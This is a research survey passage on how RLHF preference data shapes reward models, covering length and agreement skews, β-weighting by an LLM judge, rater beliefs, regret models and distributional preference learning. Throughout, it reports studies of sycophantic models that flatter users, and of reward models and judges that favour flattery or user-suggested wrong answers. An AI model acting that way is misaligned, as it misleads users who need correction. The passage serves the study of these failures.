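*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism in general. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction. Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate does not prevent sycophancy, because the raters' bias favours whichever side the user takes. The paper conjectures that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

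### Measured likings for length, lists and agreement

The skews in real comparisons are often small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the answers raters chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected 940. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier research found that training greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length. But part of raters' liking for longer answers is a real preference. The same paper describes two methods that made rewards depend less on length. Both also made the reward model worse at predicting raters' choices overall, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

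A reward model can also learn a preference that raters do not have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people on 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, adding a feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but a reward model more likely to favour it (+0.36).

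The likely cause is that these features accompany other qualities in the training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because it was also better organised or more complete. The reward model could not separate the effect of the list from the effect of those other qualities. People do seem to like lists, though, since the gap between the reward models' preferences and people's was smallest for that feature.

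The evidence on agreement is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. On a test set, the model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers 92 per cent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

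| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The user makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| The user makes a contested moral claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| The user makes an invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a bias. The clearest sign of a bias is in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. This fits the conjecture about raters who wrote the prompts themselves, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even justified agreement could teach a reward model that agreeing is good in general.

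Some reward models have learned to favour answers that the user suggests. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions that a reward model scored correctly and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward model then favoured the wrong answer between 12 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question.

Whether a preference for agreement is a mistake depends on what people want from the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those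 who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice looks like an error if they wanted advice, but not if they wanted to feel understood.

### Trusting some comparisons less than others

Horter and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but give each comparison its own β. A separate language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

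β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

A reward model learns little from a comparison with a low β. Suppose three raters pick a tempting wrong answer and one picks the right answer. With β = 1 for all four choices, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3 = 1.10. With β = 0.1 for the three suspect choices and 0.9 for the sound one, the best fit puts the right answer ahead by 1.68.

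Horter and colleagues tested this on simulated raters. They took multiple-choice questions that researchers had designed to provoke known biases, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, a small language model answered 42.4 per cent of questions correctly before training on these preferences. Training with a fixed β reduced that to about 1.7 per cent, while training with the varying β raised it to 67.6 per cent. When there were five biased choices for every sound one, the model trained with the varying β still answered 53.5 per cent correctly.

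The method relies on a judge to identify which choices are biased, and it worked only where the judge was accurate. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the varying β improved on the fixed one by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where the judge was close to guessing, it gained at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong.

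On the smaller question set, a stronger judge identified the more biased of the two answers 98 per cent of the time. The other answer was the correct one, so this judge could have labelled the data without any raters. The experiment therefore shows that a good judge can overrule bad raters, which is less useful when nobody knows the right answer. The method also cannot correct a bias that affects every comparison, because β never falls below zero. Lowering β weakens the evidence for the biased answer but does not turn it into evidence for the other one.

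### What raters think the system can do

A rater's choice may also depend on a belief about the system. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, falling off −1 and taking the safe road 0. A rater who expects the car to fall 10 per cent of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and picks it. If the trained car in fact falls 60 per cent of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the rater has taught the car to take the worse road.

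Dandekar and colleagues replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with each action's advantage. This is how much the action gains over what the rater imagines the system would otherwise do, assuming the system behaves as imagined afterwards. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), provided that raters make no random errors and the system obeys every preference. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 could lead to a loss of up to 5.

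They then simulated raters on a grid with a cliff, where the agent sometimes makes a random move. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rater's belief about random moves | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

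The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the 10 per cent column, where raters who wrongly believed the agent was flawless did better. The correct belief's advantage was modest in the last two columns.

The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. They recruited 259 participants and analysed 138, after excluding those who failed attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. The group that had seen the crash favoured caution more than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the controls.

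Dandekar and colleagues argue that the crash video did more than make people worry about accidents, which would be a change in what they wanted. In written comments, participants described the car itself as less capable after the video. But Dandekar and colleagues did not use the human comparisons to recover a reward. Their model can separate what a rater wants from what the rater believes only if the observer knows those beliefs. They suggest making the beliefs accurate by showing raters representative examples of what the system currently does.

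### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question another part of the standard model. When raters compare short clips of behaviour, it assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues think that people respond to how good the decisions were, which they measure by regret:

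regret of a clip = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts four steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 for driving closer and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for driving away. With lower regret counting as better, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98 per cent of raters prefer the van that drives closer.

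The standard model can also learn a reward that reverses the task. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions about clips of equal length, but the van now gains 1 per step instead of losing 1. A van trained on this reward would never go to its destination. The same change would alter the regret model's predictions, and the data would rule it out. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, the regret model always identifies the best policies, while the standard model sometimes cannot.

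This result depends on the assumption that raters recognise good decisions and prefer them, even when a bad decision turns out well. A rater who approves of buying a lottery ticket because it won violates this assumption.

The test with human raters is unusually informative because the researchers knew the reward. They taught participants what each event in a delivery game was worth in dollars, including a large penalty for hitting a sheep, and excluded those who had not understood. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons. The regret model predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of 57 per cent, while the standard model gave it 54 per cent.

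With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the standard model, but with large sets both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the standard model. Without those comparisons, the standard model led to driving that was worse than random.

The correction may matter less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both clips start in the same place, end the episode and involve no randomness. Two complete answers to the same prompt, with no further conversation, meet these conditions. The models would differ if raters considered the user's situation after each answer, for example whether the next question is easier to ask.

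### Learning a spread of rewards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats bias as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context could be the rater's income, their instructions or a passing temptation. The rater chooses according to u(A, z), where z is the hidden context, rather than r(A).

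They prove that standard training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention a grant for low-income students. For the 80 per cent of users with high incomes, the information is a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20 per cent it is worth 20. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But only 20 per cent of comparisons favour mentioning it, so the learned reward is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

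Their alternative learns a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts

P(rater picks A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that raters' choices about an answer depend heavily on something hidden.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which contains real raters' choices. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. They mixed the two sets and removed the labels that distinguished them. The method detected the hidden difference in instructions. The share of variation that the visible text explained was 0.53 for the mixed data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone.

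A cautious developer can use the spread to score each answer near the bottom of its range, such as at the first percentile. An answer with a mean of 3 and a spread of 2 then scores −1.65, while one with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 scores −0.16, so the developer would choose the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this rule to prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time. Another version of their method, which learns a probability for each of several possible scores, preferred it 13.4 per cent of the time with the cautious rule and 32.1 per cent without it. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the standard model.

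The improvement therefore came from the rule, which goes by the less favourable context when hidden contexts disagree. That is sensible for dangerous requests but not for the grant, which most users dislike slightly and a few need badly. The spread also doesn't show which context is the mistake. If all raters equally preferred answers that agreed with them, this bias would produce no spread and couldn't be detected this way.

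### Language models as judges of human error

Horter and colleagues' strong judge suggests that language models can recognise textbook biases, but those biases are well documented and the questions have correct answers. Judging an ordinary choice requires some idea of how people usually behave, and language models have been wrong about that. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people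 had been.

In a second experiment, the models did the reverse and inferred preferences from choices. They ranked 47 choices among groups of candies by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with that of a rational model. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

A language model can agree almost perfectly with human onlookers, the standard Evans and colleagues used, because both make the same mistake about the person they are observing. A judge that expects people to choose rationally would tend to take a rater's preference for a long answer as a sign that the length was useful.

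Liu and colleagues ran the preference experiment in spring 2024, and today's models are far more capable. But in their study, more capable models assumed that people were more rational than less capable models did, so progress since then may not have fixed the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for testing AI systems with the methods of behavioural science, still lists this problem among the known limitations of language models.

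Newer studies differ on whether models have more trouble inferring what people want or acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, finds that models represent what a person meant more reliably than they act on it. For example, when someone shares a finished project, the model criticises the code. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tests whether AI agents can learn any of 290 household preferences, such as whether someone wants an apple washed or cut, from what the person did before. The agents failed mainly at inferring the preference and were better at planning once they had it. The tasks differ, since a message often makes its purpose fairly clear, while a household preference has to be worked out from several actions. The agents did much better when they had to state the inferred preference before acting, which may also help models act on what they infer from messages.

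*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also makes the inference explicit. Much like Evans and colleagues' algorithm, its method infers a simulated person's tastes from their route to a restaurant, but it uses a language model to estimate how likely each move would be under each possible set of tastes. If the model overestimates how rationally people act, its estimates will carry that error into the inference.

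A judge can also have a stronger bias than the raters it is meant to correct. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges did so roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A judge's instructions matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had picked as likely to cause trouble. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. If a judge with such a bias set β for each comparison, it could give the most weight to the raters who liked being flattered.
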